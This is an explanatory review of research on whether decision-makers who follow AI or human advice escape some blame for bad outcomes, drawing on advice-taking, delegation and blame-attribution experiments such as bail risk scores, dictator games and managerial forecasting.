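# Following AI advice as a way of sharing blame for bad outcomes

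## What does it mean to share blame by following advice?

People often ask for advice before making a difficult decision because a second opinion can correct a mistake. Someone who consulted an expert can also point to that expert if things go wrong, and so may not have to bear the blame alone. In *Receiving Other People's Advice*, Yaniv (2004) treated accuracy as a major motive for seeking advice but added, citing earlier work by Harvey and Fischer, that seeking advice implies sharing responsibility for the outcome.

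The adviser is increasingly a computer system. AI advice is a prediction or recommendation from such a system, anything from a points-based risk score to a language model's answer. The decision-maker is the person who makes the final choice and must answer for it, and who remains free to reject the advice. Decision-makers may hope that following AI advice will spread the blame, but that depends on observers such as voters, jurors and superiors, who may not accept this as an excuse. Officials' expectations of how observers will react shape their decisions, even when those expectations are wrong.

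### Two ways to end in harm

Suppose a magistrate must decide whether to release an arrested man or detain him until trial, and a risk-assessment program has made a recommendation. The magistrate releases him, and a month later he robs a shop and injures the owner.

Because there were only two options, the magistrate either followed wrong advice to release the man or overrode right advice to detain him. Where there are more options, there are more cases. A doctor, for example, can reject one wrong dose and then choose another. "Right" and "wrong" here are judgments made in hindsight. If nine in ten people like this man would have stayed out of trouble, a recommendation to release him could be sound even if he then committed a robbery.

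Needless detention also does harm, but the harm is much harder to see. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a man arrested in Kentucky in 2018 who could not pay $7,500 bail and spent 83 days in jail before his trial. Nobody can observe whether he would have come to court if the judge had let him go. Similarly, when a loan officer turns an applicant away, nobody can observe whether the applicant would have repaid the loan. In such jobs only the lenient choice can produce a visible mistake, so it attracts most of the blame.

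### The following discount and the overriding penalty

Imagine that observers rate the magistrate's blame for the robbery from 0 to 100. The scores below are invented.

| What happened before the robbery | Blame |
|---|---|
| The magistrate released the man without any advice | 60 |
| The advice was to release, and the magistrate followed it | 50 |
| The advice was to detain, and the magistrate overrode it | 75 |

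The following discount is blame without advice minus blame after following advice, or 60 − 50 = 10. The overriding penalty is blame after overriding advice minus blame without advice, or 75 − 60 = 15. When the two are added, the no-advice score cancels out, leaving 75 − 50 = 25, which is the advantage of following advice once it exists. A magistrate who has a recommendation on file can no longer decide without one, so the 60 in the first row is no longer a possible outcome.

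Following can therefore be the safer choice even when the discount is zero. If the 50 were 60, observers would give no credit for following the program, but following would still draw 15 points less blame than ignoring it. Following would remain safer even if observers slightly resented the magistrate's reliance on a machine and put the score at 65. A study that finds no following discount therefore doesn't show that officials are free to ignore the advice. But without a discount, an AI system brought in to protect an official from blame provides no new protection, and it adds the risk of being blamed for ignoring its advice.

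The 25-point difference is between two releases that end in the same robbery. Before deciding, a magistrate must also consider how likely each option is to end in visible harm, and detention rarely does. Advice to detain therefore reinforces a caution that magistrates already have reason to feel, while advice to release works against it. Self-protective deference means following advice because one expects it to reduce blame, not because it seems right.

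Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, predicted that observers would punish a selfish act less if advice had encouraged it and more if advice had discouraged it. They based this on attribution theory, a psychological account of how people trace behaviour either to someone's character or to their circumstances. Advice that encourages a bad act is a circumstance, so the act looks less deliberate. Someone who commits the act against advice has resisted outside pressure, so it looks more like their own choice. The magistrate's case is an honest misjudgment of risk rather than a selfish act, and observers could assign more blame there simply because the magistrate had been warned.

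### Advice, delegation and recommendation

Taking advice and then deciding differs from delegating, which means handing over the decision itself. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) places decision-making systems on a spectrum. At one end, officials receive nothing from an algorithm, and at the other, a rule based on an algorithm dictates the outcome. In between, officials make the final decision with the help of a prediction, or of a prediction and a recommendation. Only these middle settings involve advice. An official who delegates may be held responsible for choosing the machine, but has made no choice about the particular defendant. A magistrate who takes advice does make that choice, so evidence about blame for delegating does not automatically apply to them.

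To turn a prediction of how likely an outcome is into a recommendation about what to do, somebody must decide how much risk is acceptable. This is why Albright calls a recommendation the result of a "normative mapping from predictions to actions".

When advice is only a prediction, it is often unclear whether a decision follows or overrides it, which makes the discount and the penalty hard to define. Kentucky's bail system shows how adding a recommendation changes this. McKay explains that from March 2011, officials there scored defendants on a list of questions, with points for answers such as a new charge while another case was pending (7) or earlier misdemeanour convictions (2). A total of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high, and judges saw the category but not the total. In June 2011 legislators kept the scoring but added a recommendation against money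 bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. A judge who demanded money bail from a moderate-risk defendant in May overrode no recommendation, but the same decision in July went against one.

### What observers are asked to judge

Responsibility, blame, punishment and liability mean different things, though people often use them as synonyms in everyday speech. Responsibility is how much people attribute an outcome to someone, and blame is how much they condemn that person for it. For example, a surgeon can be wholly responsible for a successful operation, but nobody would blame the surgeon for it. Punishment is what people make the person suffer, and liability is what the law makes the person answer for.

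Researchers measure blame in different ways. Some ask people for a rating, which records an opinion and costs the rater nothing. Others ask mock jurors whether a defendant's conduct fell short of a legal standard, and a juror can decide that it didn't while still thinking poorly of the defendant. Leib and colleagues also made punishment cost money. Their evaluators read about real people who had either kept 100 points for themselves or taken 60 and left 40 to a charity. Each evaluator had 70 points and could spend up to 20 on punishment, with every point spent taking 3 from the person being judged.

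The same evaluators then divided responsibility on a single scale, where 0 put all of it on the decision-maker and 100 put all of it on the adviser. Evaluators could not hold both fully responsible, because assigning more responsibility to one meant assigning less to the other. Separate ratings for each party would allow this.

### Outcome bias

Observers usually judge a decision after they know how it turned out. Outcome bias is their tendency to think worse of the same decision when it ends badly, even when they know everything the decision-maker knew at the time. Baron and Hershey (1988) demonstrated it in five experiments with students in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*.

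In the first experiment, 20 students read about a 55-year-old man with a painful heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients died from it. His physician decided to operate. The students rated the thinking behind the decision on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students afterwards whether the outcome should have counted. One was unsure, and seven said no, although all seven had shown the bias in their ratings.

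A bad outcome can fairly count as some evidence of a bad decision when observers do not know what the decision-maker knew. Baron and Hershey tried to prevent that inference by stating the odds. In a real case, a risk score on file partly serves the same purpose, because it records one estimate of the danger made before anyone knew the result.

Their third experiment is relevant to overriding advice. Forty students judged other people's choices between monetary gambles after learning what the rejected option would have paid. On a scale from 30 to −30, they rated a choice about 5 points lower when the rejected option would have done better. An overridden recommendation is a rejected option that everyone can see, so this result is another reason to expect a penalty for overriding. However, the students were rating the quality of someone's thinking about money, not blame for an injury.

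The last experiment measured delegation by asking 111 students to imagine another student choosing card decks for both of them, and then to say whether they would let that student choose again. After two wins, 18 became more willing and 1 less willing. After two losses, 5 became more willing and 20 less willing, although the draws were a matter of luck.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case online with 692 people, each of whom read only one version. The decision's average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure, a larger gap than in 1988. Unlike the earlier students, most participants thought the outcome should count, and only 44 answered below the middle of the scale when asked. Participants rated the decision worse after a failure, but they also rated the decision-maker as less responsible (5.51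 out of 7, compared with 6.01 after a success). A researcher who had asked only about responsibility might have concluded that people judged the decision-maker less harshly after a failure.

Much of the research on AI advice uses vignette experiments, in which people read randomly assigned versions of a short story and judge the characters. If every version ends in the same harm, subtracting one version's blame score from another's removes any outcome bias they share, but not the outcome's effect on how people judge the advice. For example, if a magistrate follows a recommendation to release a defendant who then commits a robbery, the recommendation looks foolish in hindsight, and perhaps the magistrate does too for trusting it.

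### Measuring the use of advice

How far people use advice is a separate matter from how others judge them for it, and psychologists have a standard experiment for the purpose. Participants make a first estimate, see somebody else's, and then give a final one. Yaniv asked 30 students for the dates of 15 historical events, showed them each question again with an estimate from another student, and paid a bonus for accurate final answers. The weight on advice is the share of the distance to the advice that a person moves:

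weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it fully. One of Yaniv's questions was when the Suez Canal opened. Suppose a student first says 1905, reads the advice 1830, and settles on 1890. The student has moved 15 years out of a possible 75, a weight of 0.2. The average weight in Yaniv's experiment was 0.27, which would have brought this student to about 1885. Averaging the two dates would have given 1867 or 1868, close to the true date of 1869.

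Such caution is typical. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets and found an average weight of 0.39. The average rose to 0.48 when the adviser's description suggested high quality and fell to 0.32 when it suggested low quality.

People also move towards advice that carries an AI label. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026), 69 participants made forecasts as city managers and received preset advice labelled as coming from different sources. The average weight they gave the advice was 0.38 for the city's own AI system, 0.41 for a personal AI assistant and 0.44 for a human expert. The order changed under a second method, which gives more influence to rounds where the advice was far from the first forecast. The weights were then 0.65 for the city's system and 0.55 for each of the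 other two. Participants also all saw the sources in the same sequence and on different tasks, so these figures can't be used to rank the sources.

The measure has limits for studying blame. It needs numerical estimates, but the magistrate can only release or detain, so researchers must instead count how often people follow the advice. It also usually records a move away from the advice as zero, as Bailey and colleagues point out. The larger problem is that it doesn't show why people follow the advice. Yaniv's students stood to gain from being accurate and answered to no one, so their 0.27 probably reflects how much they believed the advice. A judge or doctor who gave advice the same weight might believe it, or might want to share the blame. To distinguish these motives, researchers need an experiment that changes what the decision-maker stands to lose while keeping the advice equally good.

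## Do people take advice partly to spread responsibility?

If people take advice partly to share responsibility, they should take more of it when a mistake would be more serious, even if the advice is no better. Harvey and Fischer (1997), in *Taking Advice*, looked for this pattern in a task where some judgments mattered more than others. They gave participants a low, medium or high level of training, then a test session in which participants no longer got feedback but could take advice.

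Participants took more advice from advisers who had more experience than they did, especially when the gap was wide. This is also what people would do if they wanted better answers. But even experienced participants took some advice from novices, which Harvey and Fischer attributed to a reluctance to reject help completely. The importance of a judgment affected only experienced participants, who could tell which judgments were important. They took about twice as much advice on the most important judgments as on others. Harvey and Fischer concluded that these participants were sharing responsibility when the risk from an error was high.

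### Caution as a rival explanation

The participants may simply have been more careful when more was at stake. Whether care should lead to more advice-taking depends on what the advice does for accuracy. Suppose that a person's estimates and an adviser's both miss the truth at random, that their errors are unrelated, and that the final answer is a weighted average of the two. The most accurate answer comes from this weight on advice:

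best weight = (own error)² ÷ [(own error)² + (adviser's error)²]

Each "error" is the typical size of a miss. An expert who is usually off by 10, with a novice adviser who is usually off by 20, should give the advice a weight of 100 ÷ 500, or 0.2. The formula does not include the importance of the judgment. If every mistake did twice as much harm, the expected harm would double at every weight, and 0.2 would still be the best. So someone who cared only about accuracy and already used advice well would give it the same weight in trivial and important judgments.

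But many people don't use advice well. Yaniv's students gave each other's estimates a weight of only 0.27, when the formula gives 0.5 for an adviser as accurate as oneself. If weighing advice takes effort, people might neglect it when little is at stake and use it properly when an error would be serious. Important decisions may also make people less sure of themselves. Either would produce Harvey and Fischer's result without anyone wanting to share responsibility, so the result fits their interpretation but does not establish it. A stronger test would keep the stakes the same and change only whether anyone else will know who made the decision.

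People in some professions, such as the auditors who examine companies' accounts, always expect someone to check their decisions. *Determinants of the justifiability of performance in ill-structured audit tasks* (Kennedy, Kleinmuntz and Peecher, 1997) is about the justifiability of auditors' work. Justifying a decision isn't quite the same as sharing responsibility for it. An auditor who consults a colleague about a doubtful debt can later argue that the judgment was reasonable while accepting full responsibility for it. Advice could therefore reduce blame without moving any of it to the adviser.

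### Passing the choice to someone else

Mary Steffel, a marketing researcher, and her co-authors studied delegation rather than advice. Northeastern University's *New research explores why people 'pass the buck'* describes an experiment in which participants saw a list of unappealing hotels and could choose one or hand over the choice. Some were booking for themselves, some for a boss who would know they were in charge of the decision, and some for a boss who would not know.

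Participants delegated more often when the boss would know. The boss's night would have been equally poor either way, so this difference is good evidence that participants wanted to avoid blame. But they also delegated more for a boss who would never find out, and so could not blame them, than for themselves. Steffel concluded that the prospect of feeling responsible for someone else's bad outcome is enough to make people delegate.

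The same research showed that people avoided delegating a choice if they would still be officially responsible for the result. They also avoided delegating to junior co-workers, regardless of who was officially responsible, because they expected to be blamed anyway. The person they delegated to needed enough authority to take on the responsibility. A computer program has no rank or official position, which could make it a poor candidate for taking on responsibility.

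*Delegating Decisions* (Steffel and Williams, 2017) reported eight experiments in which people delegated more as choices became harder. The other person's expertise made no difference, which suggests that people weren't mainly after a better decision. The importance of the choice made no difference either, which seems at odds with Harvey and Fischer's finding that importance roughly doubled the use of advice. This may be because people rely more on advice when a decision is important but are no more willing to let someone else make it.

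Steffel and Williams found that people delegate choices partly to avoid regret. People feel disappointed whenever a choice turns out badly, but they feel regret only when they were responsible for the choice. Delegating can't prevent disappointment, because the other person may also choose badly, but it can spare them regret. In the experiments, expecting either emotion contributed to delegation, but only expected regret led to it directly.

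This strategy makes sense only if people expect delegation to lower their own responsibility. In a pilot study, 196 people imagined having to choose between two ice cream flavours they had ranked fourth and fifth out of 14, and then disliking what they got. They predicted, on a scale from 1 to 7, how responsible they would consider themselves and Jenny, the server. If they had chosen the flavour themselves, they gave themselves 5.91 and Jenny 1.69. If they had asked Jenny to choose, they gave themselves 4.52 and Jenny 3.27. Jenny gained about as much responsibility as they lost, but they still considered themselves more responsible than Jenny.

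### Does delegating actually shift the blame?

In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) tested whether people delegate decisions to avoid blame and whether this works. Students in Zurich played for real money in groups of four, with 20 points to divide, each worth 3 Swiss francs. One player, the leader, could choose a fair split of 5 points each or an unfair one that gave 9 points each to the leader and a second player, the deputy, and 1 point each to two receivers. The leader could also hand the choice to the deputy, who would gain just as much from the unfair split.

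One receiver, picked at random, could then give up one point to take up to 7 points away from the other players. All the receivers decided in advance how they would punish the other players in each possible course of events. The average punishments were as follows.

| What happened | Points the leader lost | Points the deputy lost |
|---|---|---|
| The leader chose the unfair split | 4.27 | 0.75 |
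| The leader delegated, and the deputy chose the unfair split | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| The leader delegated, and the deputy chose the fair split | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| The leader chose the fair split | 0.19 | 0.15 |

Delegating the choice let leaders avoid about 70 percent of the punishment for an unfair split. The two players' combined punishment hardly changed (5.02 points when the leader chose and 5.27 when the deputy did), so the receivers mostly shifted punishment from the leader to the deputy.

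In a version of the game without punishment, 17 percent of leaders delegated, compared with 56 percent when punishment was possible. The versions differed in no other way, so the increase is strong evidence that people delegate to avoid punishment. Delegating also left leaders with more points. Deputies chose the unfair split 40 percent of the time, so a leader who delegated could expect 0.4 × (9 − 1.31) + 0.6 × (5 − 0.24) = 5.93 points after punishment, compared with 4.73 for choosing the unfair split directly and 4.80 for choosing the fair one.

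Receivers continued to punish mainly the deputy even with practice, when other students played the game ten times in changing groups. Leaders delegated in 53 percent of cases in the first five rounds and 66 percent in the last five.

Still, leaders could not shift all the blame by delegating. After an unfair split, a leader who had delegated lost more points than a deputy did when the leader chose the split (1.31 against 0.75). The leader, unlike the deputy, could have guaranteed a fair split. Delegating also protected leaders less in a version where they could delegate only to a computerised die with a known 40 percent chance of an unfair result. When the die came up unfair, they lost 2.98 points, compared with 4.64 for choosing unfairly themselves. That cut the punishment by about a third, whereas delegating to a person had cut it by more than two-thirds.

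Bartling and Fischbacher explained who received the punishment with a simple measure of responsibility. It looks at how far each player's move raised the probability of the unfair split:

responsibility = rise in probability due to one player's move ÷ total rise due to all players' moves

Based on the players' actual choices, the chance of an unfair split was about 39 percent before anyone moved. Delegating raised it to 40 percent, and an unfair choice by the deputy then raised it to 100 percent. The leader contributed about 1 of the 61 percentage points, or 2 percent of the responsibility. But the leader received a quarter of the two players' combined punishment, perhaps because receivers did not know these frequencies and thought delegation raised the chance of an unfair split more than it did.

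The measure also shows why taking advice might protect people less than delegating does. Someone who takes advice still makes the final choice, so they are more like the deputy than the leader. Deputies lost 3.96 points for an unfair choice, only slightly less than the 4.27 that leaders lost for making one alone, so the leader's involvement protected them very little. Deputies differ from people who take advice, though, because nobody had recommended the unfair split to them.

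Suppose an adviser recommends a bad option, raising the chance that the decision-maker chooses it from 40 to 70 percent, and the decision-maker then chooses it. The adviser added 30 percentage points and the decision-maker added the remaining 30, so each has half the responsibility. Bartling and Fischbacher did not test advice, but their measure implies that advice shifts blame only if observers believe it influenced the decision. If a manager settled on a plan before hiring consultants to endorse it, observers who knew this would blame the manager just as much as if there had been no consultants.

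### Defensive decisions at work

*C. Y. A* (Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer, 2018), short for "cover your ass", describes managers who take advice to spread responsibility. They have already made up their minds but hire a consulting firm as a scapegoat in case the plan fails. The paper calls this a defensive decision, meaning that a manager chooses an option for self-protection while believing another is best for the organisation. Here, the better option would have been not to pay for consultants.

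Artinger and colleagues asked 950 managers in a large German public administration about the ten most important decisions they had made in the previous 12 months. On average, 2.5 of the ten were at least partly defensive. Eighty percent of the managers reported at least one such decision, and 17 percent said at least half of theirs were defensive. Managers reported fewer defensive decisions when their team treated failure as something to learn from instead of looking for a culprit (correlation of −0.31).

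But much of this has little to do with blame. Of the examples the managers gave, 35 percent concerned avoiding conflict with colleagues or subordinates, and 19 percent concerned giving in to pressure from superiors. One manager kept a senior colleague on the team to avoid a confrontation, despite expecting serious harm to the team and its services. That decision probably invited more blame later. Other examples came from staff shortages or a lack of motivation. The share of important decisions that managers distorted specifically to avoid blame may therefore be well below a quarter. The questionnaire also did not cover how often managers took advice to protect themselves from blame.

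The survey may also have missed some defensive decisions. Managers may be reluctant to admit to them even anonymously. Managers also passed the survey invitation down the hierarchy, and Artinger and colleagues suspect that those who feared embarrassing answers from their subordinates did not forward it.

A survey of this kind also can't show that fear of blame causes defensive decisions, since managers who decide defensively may create fearful teams. Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues (2025), in *Coping with uncertainty*, addressed this with an experiment in which 315 managers responded to scenarios. The managers made more defensive decisions when psychological safety was low, meaning that people did not feel safe admitting mistakes, and the leader also lacked authenticity. An authentic leader made up for the lack of safety. The researchers' first estimate of what defensive decisions cost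 the organisation in missed opportunities was 10.8 percent of its annual revenue.

### Why following bad advice can feel worse

Steffel and Williams's participants expected to feel less responsible if somebody else was involved. In *Kicking Yourself*, Woolley and Sah (2025) found the opposite when people followed bad advice and then experienced the result. Participants chose between two lotteries, one of which had clearly better prizes. An adviser who knew no more than the participants first recommended the worse lottery to some of them. In four of the five studies, participants then received the lowest possible prize, 10 cents.

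People who had received advice felt more to blame than those who had decided alone, and felt they had more control over what happened. They thought about how they could have ignored the advice and won something better. They did not blame the adviser more. One of the five studies was in person, with 200 people and physical prizes, and the other four were online, with up to 1,200 people each.

The comparison leaves some doubt about how much the advice itself contributed. People who decided alone presumably picked the better lottery in most cases, so a prize of 10 cents was bad luck. People who followed the advice had picked a lottery they could see was worse, and they might have blamed themselves just as much if they had picked it without advice. The cleanest comparison would be with people who did that, but there would be few of them.

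The result also has a narrow scope. According to Woolley and Sah's abstract, the extra self-blame appeared only when people went against their own better judgment, not when they rejected poor advice or followed advice they agreed with. Someone who has no opinion, or who finds two options equally good, has no better judgment to go against. Steffel and Williams's ice cream flavours were close to that case, so their participants' expectations may have been accurate.

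But people can also be wrong about how they will feel. Woolley and Sah found that people comparing the options side by side expected to feel less to blame for a bad outcome if they had followed someone else's suggestion. People choose whether to follow advice before they know how they will feel, so this expectation can lead them to follow it even if they end up feeling no less to blame.

### Conscience and audience

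Following advice can make someone feel worse about a bad outcome and still protect them from other people's blame, because other people don't know what they were thinking. Suppose the magistrate in the robbery case thought the man was dangerous but followed the program's recommendation to release him. After the robbery, the magistrate remembers wanting to detain him. The man would have been in jail without the program, so the magistrate can imagine that outcome especially vividly. A disciplinary panel, unaware of the magistrate's doubts, sees only that the decision matched the recommendation, which suggests that the release was reasonable at the time.

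The panel can also reprimand the magistrate or end a career, which a bad conscience cannot do. So an official who expects to feel guilty either way may still want a recommendation on file. Bartling and Fischbacher's leaders lost fewer points when they delegated, however they felt about it. Steffel's hotel experiment shows that people respond to both pressures. Participants delegated choices they were making for the boss even when the boss would not know, and they delegated more often when the boss would know.

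Delegating a decision may leave a person with a clearer conscience than taking advice. Woolley and Sah's participants blamed themselves because they could have ignored the adviser. Someone who delegates the whole decision has no advice to ignore, though they can still regret delegating.

Protection from an audience's blame also depends on the audience not knowing about the private doubt. If the magistrate had emailed a colleague that the man seemed dangerous, the panel could compare the decision with the magistrate's own judgment as well as the program's. It might then seem that the magistrate had known better than to follow the recommendation, and the panel could blame the magistrate for the same reason that the magistrate feels to blame.

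## Does an AI adviser serve this purpose as well as a human one?

Nearly all the advisers in the research described so far were people. In 2006, nine years after *Taking Advice* proposed that people use advisers to share responsibility, the psychologists Bonaccio and Dalal suggested that this motive and similar ones "become salient only in the case of human advisors".

An AI adviser might seem less useful than a human one for sharing blame, because if a machine can't take any of the blame, the decision-maker is left with all of it. An employer can reprimand a human adviser, demand an apology or hire someone else next time, but can't usefully reprimand a forecasting program. *Advice from artificial intelligence* (2024), a review that Dalal co-wrote, reports a related argument, that AI cannot meet the conditions for moral responsibility.

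A decision-maker can be blamed less without anyone else being blamed more. A nurse who gives the wrong dose because a scale showed the wrong weight is less to blame than one who guessed the weight, although nobody blames the scale. People can also blame whoever built or bought the machine. The machine may even be a more convenient scapegoat than a colleague, who could dispute the decision-maker's account of what happened.

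In *Do patients trust computers?*, Promberger and Baron (2006) asked people whether they would have an operation in various medical scenarios. People were more likely to follow a physician's recommendation than a computer program's. They also said they would feel less responsible if they followed a recommendation than if they decided against it. That difference could come from relief at following advice, discomfort at overriding it, or both. People may have preferred the physician simply because they expected better advice.

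### An experiment with managers

Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch (2023), in *Managerial advice-taking*, tried to separate the wish for better advice from the wish to share responsibility. They recruited 225 managers in Germany, Austria and Switzerland and kept the 143 who passed all the comprehension questions. Each manager imagined running a business unit that made walking aids and had to decide how many to produce in the coming year. The managers saw five years of sales and their adviser's past forecasts, then a forecast for the sixth year, which they could adjust. All the managers saw the same numbers, but some were told that the adviser was a human marketing expert and others that it was an AI that specialised in forecasting.

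The forecasts were deliberately bad. Sales grew by about 5 percent a year, with random ups and downs, but the forecasts came from a formula that is unsuitable for growing sales:

new forecast = 0.7 × last year's sales + 0.3 × last year's forecast

Suppose last year's sales were 240,000 and the forecast had been 220,000. The formula gives 234,000, which is less than last year's sales, whereas 5 percent growth would bring sales to 252,000. A manager who noticed this could improve the forecast by raising it.

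The managers had some reason to do so, because they earned €1.25 plus a bonus of up to 67 cents that shrank as their error grew. If they missed actual sales by more than 10 percent, the company's board would also question their competence, and they would have to write a justification of at least 200 characters. Managers with what the researchers called a "blamable" adviser did not have to justify a forecast they had left unadjusted, however wrong it turned out to be. Managers with an "unblamable" adviser had no such exemption.

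The adjustments below are percentages of the adviser's forecast, so changing a forecast of 234,000 to 245,700 is a 5 percent adjustment. The errors are percentages of actual sales.

| Adviser | Managers | Average adjustment | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, unblamable | 43 | 5.05% | 16.98% |
| Human, blamable | 23 | 2.76% | 18.40% |
| AI, unblamable | 44 | 5.18% | 16.96% |
| AI, blamable | 33 | 5.99% | 16.97% |

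Managers who could blame a human expert adjusted the expert's forecast only about half as much as those who could not, and their own forecasts were less accurate. Managers who could blame an AI adjusted its forecast slightly more than those who could not, and were equally accurate. A general dislike of algorithms doesn't explain this difference, because managers adjusted the two advisers' forecasts by almost the same amount when neither could be a scapegoat. They also trusted the two about equally and considered them about equally competent.

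Aschauer and colleagues concluded that managers prefer human scapegoats, probably because they expect superiors to blame a person more readily than a program. That may well be true in real companies, but in the experiment the exemption was the same for both advisers, so a manager who believed the instructions had no reason to expect less protection from the AI.

The managers who felt comfortable with the AI were an exception. A questionnaire asked managers how they felt about interacting with their adviser, and the researchers used the answers as a measure of its "social competence". Among managers who could blame the AI, those who gave it a low score adjusted its forecast by 6.85 percent, and those who gave it a high score adjusted it by 4.48 percent. Those who gave it a high score had an average error above 18 percent, like managers who could blame a human, while those who gave it a low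 score had an average error of 15.85 percent.

All the managers with an AI adviser read about the same AI, so the scores reflected differences between managers. The result may therefore not mean that a more sociable AI makes a better scapegoat. Managers who felt at ease with machines may have been more willing to accept a machine's forecast for other reasons. Only 33 managers could blame the AI, so dividing them at the median left about 16 in each group.

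### Avoiding blame or avoiding work?

The main claim, that managers shift blame onto human advisers but not onto AI, is also based on small groups. Being able to blame the adviser lowered the average adjustment by 2.29 percentage points when the adviser was human and raised it by 0.81 points when it was an AI, a gap of 3.10 points. After Aschauer and colleagues controlled for managers' characteristics, trust and satisfaction with the advice, the gap was 4.12 points (p = 0.059). If there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 6 percent of the time. Individual adjustments ranged from nothing to 31 percent, so a few unusual managers could noticeably move the average in a group of 23.

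The evidence that blaming a human made forecasts worse is weaker. The p-value was 0.09 in a one-tailed test, which only counts differences in the predicted direction. A test that counted differences in either direction would give about 0.18.

The comprehension questions may also have made the two groups of managers less comparable. Of the managers who passed, 87 had an unblamable adviser and 56 had a blamable one. If the researchers split the original 225 evenly, about three-quarters of the first group passed but only half of the second, perhaps because the exemption was one more rule to understand. Managers who passed the harder version may have been more careful or patient than those who passed the easier one, which could affect their forecasts.

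Managers may also have made smaller adjustments simply to avoid a writing task. Leaving a blamable adviser's forecast alone spared them that task as well as the board's criticism. Under the bonus rule, the additional error among managers who could blame a human would have cost each of them about 5 cents on average. Someone taking a 16-minute online study might gladly give that up to avoid writing a couple of sentences, without thinking about blame.

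Aschauer and colleagues replied that managers who wanted to avoid effort would have done the same with the AI, since leaving its forecast alone would have saved them just as much writing. This argument is reasonable, but it relies on the gap between the human and the AI, which could be due to chance. A better test would have everyone write an account of the same length and vary only whether the board blamed the manager or the adviser for a bad forecast.

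Managers also rated how responsible they felt on a scale from 1 to 7. They felt less responsible when they could blame the adviser, whether it was human (p = 0.001) or an AI (p = 0.010). Whether the adviser was human had almost no correlation with how responsible they felt. These results are statistically much stronger than the difference in adjustments, and they count against Bonaccio and Dalal's claim. However, managers didn't make more use of the AI's advice when they could blame it.

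### Choosing an adviser

The managers could not choose their adviser, but people often can, and someone who wants to share the blame might choose a person over a program. In *Choosing between human and algorithmic advisors* (2023), 806 participants faced a medical or a financial decision. They rated how responsible a human adviser and an algorithmic one would be, and chose between them. Some first learned that they could not pass responsibility to the adviser.

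Participants considered the human adviser more responsible than the algorithm, and their views of the advisers' responsibility affected which one they preferred. Telling them that they could not pass on responsibility changed their view of the human adviser's responsibility, but not of the algorithm's. This fits Bonaccio and Dalal's idea better than the managers' feelings do. However, asking about responsibility may have made participants think about it more when choosing an adviser. The decision was also imaginary, with no real consequences for them.

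In *Blame the Machine?*, Maasland and Weißmüller (2022) asked 288 participants, mostly young professionals and graduate students in Germany, to imagine being an executive and predict how well ten software engineers would perform as consultants. Some participants read that the company would promote employees with high scores, and others that it would dismiss employees with low scores. Before starting, participants could choose to use an algorithm's predictions instead of their own.

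If people delegate to algorithms to avoid blame, they should do so more often when someone might lose a job. 25 percent delegated when the decision was about dismissals and 21 percent when it was about promotions, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.37). Seeing the algorithm make mistakes mattered more. Only 15 percent of participants delegated after ten practice predictions that showed how far off the algorithm was, compared with 30 percent of those who had no practice, even though the algorithm was about as accurate as people.

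An algorithm with known errors may also offer less protection, because anyone who relies on it can expect to be asked why. Aschauer and colleagues similarly expected a manager's superior to accept an adviser as an excuse only if the adviser was well regarded, so an adviser that kept making bad forecasts would eventually stop being useful as a scapegoat.

The similar rates for dismissals and promotions are only weak evidence that people don't use algorithms to avoid blame, because no employees lost their jobs and no superior reviewed the decisions. Maasland and Weißmüller also did not let participants delegate to a person, so the experiment can't show whether they would have preferred one. In an earlier experiment by Stout and colleagues (2014), people who expected to have to justify their decisions preferred to let a software agent make travel arrangements instead of deciding for themselves.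 This suggests people may delegate to software when they expect to be held accountable, but delegating a travel booking is different from taking advice about it.

### Do people feel less responsible after AI advice?

*Following wrong suggestions* (Beretta, Zancanaro and Lepri, 2019) compared how people feel after following bad advice from a person and from a computer. Participants imagined going to a shop to buy one smartphone and leaving with another at the same price, because either a clerk or an algorithm-based website had suggested it. In the scenario, they later realised that the first phone would have suited them better.

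Participants felt less responsible for the choice when the suggestion came from the computer than when it came from the clerk. On a scale from 1 to 10, their average ratings were 6.6 and 8.4 (p = 0.09). When they considered the same choice a year later in the story, the averages were 6.4 and 8.1 (p = 0.04). If only people could share responsibility, we would expect higher ratings after the computer's suggestion.

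The evidence is weak, though. Beretta and colleagues kept only 38 of their 85 participants, removing 26 for inconsistent answers about whether they were sorry or satisfied and 13 for taking too long. They found no differences in regret, disappointment or guilt. With four feelings and two points in the story, there were at least eight comparisons, so one p-value of 0.04 is not surprising. People may also have suspected the clerk of wanting to sell a particular phone and blamed themselves for being fooled. Nobody in the experiment chose a phone without advice, so the results can't show whether the computer's suggestion reduced responsibility or the clerk's increased it.

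Research on shared decisions has not settled the matter either. Christina Strobel and Oliver Kirchkamp used a version of the dictator game, in which one player normally divides money with another who has no say. In their version, either two people or a person and a machine decided the division together. Their conference paper, *Sharing responsibility with a machine* (Strobel and Kirchkamp, 2017), reported that the type of partner strongly affected how responsible people felt. Their working paper with the same title (Kirchkamp and Strobel, 2018) reported no such effect, and neither did the article they published in 2019. Both the conference paper and the published article found that the type of partner had only a small, statistically insignificant effect on what people chose.

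The change in the results is a good reason not to rely on the strong effect in the 2017 version, although the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that people share responsibility as well with machines as with humans. A machine partner also differs from an adviser because it helps make the decision.

PsyPost's *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows* describes another experiment with a machine partner. Participants had to stop a growing shape before it turned red and they lost many points. In some rounds they were alone, and in others a virtual partner could also stop the shape. The researchers concluded that virtual partners also produce the bystander effect, which is people's tendency to feel less responsible for acting when someone else could act. This is some evidence that a machine can weaken a person's sense of responsibility, but the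 virtual partner could prevent the loss directly, which an adviser can't do.

### When the advice is unethical

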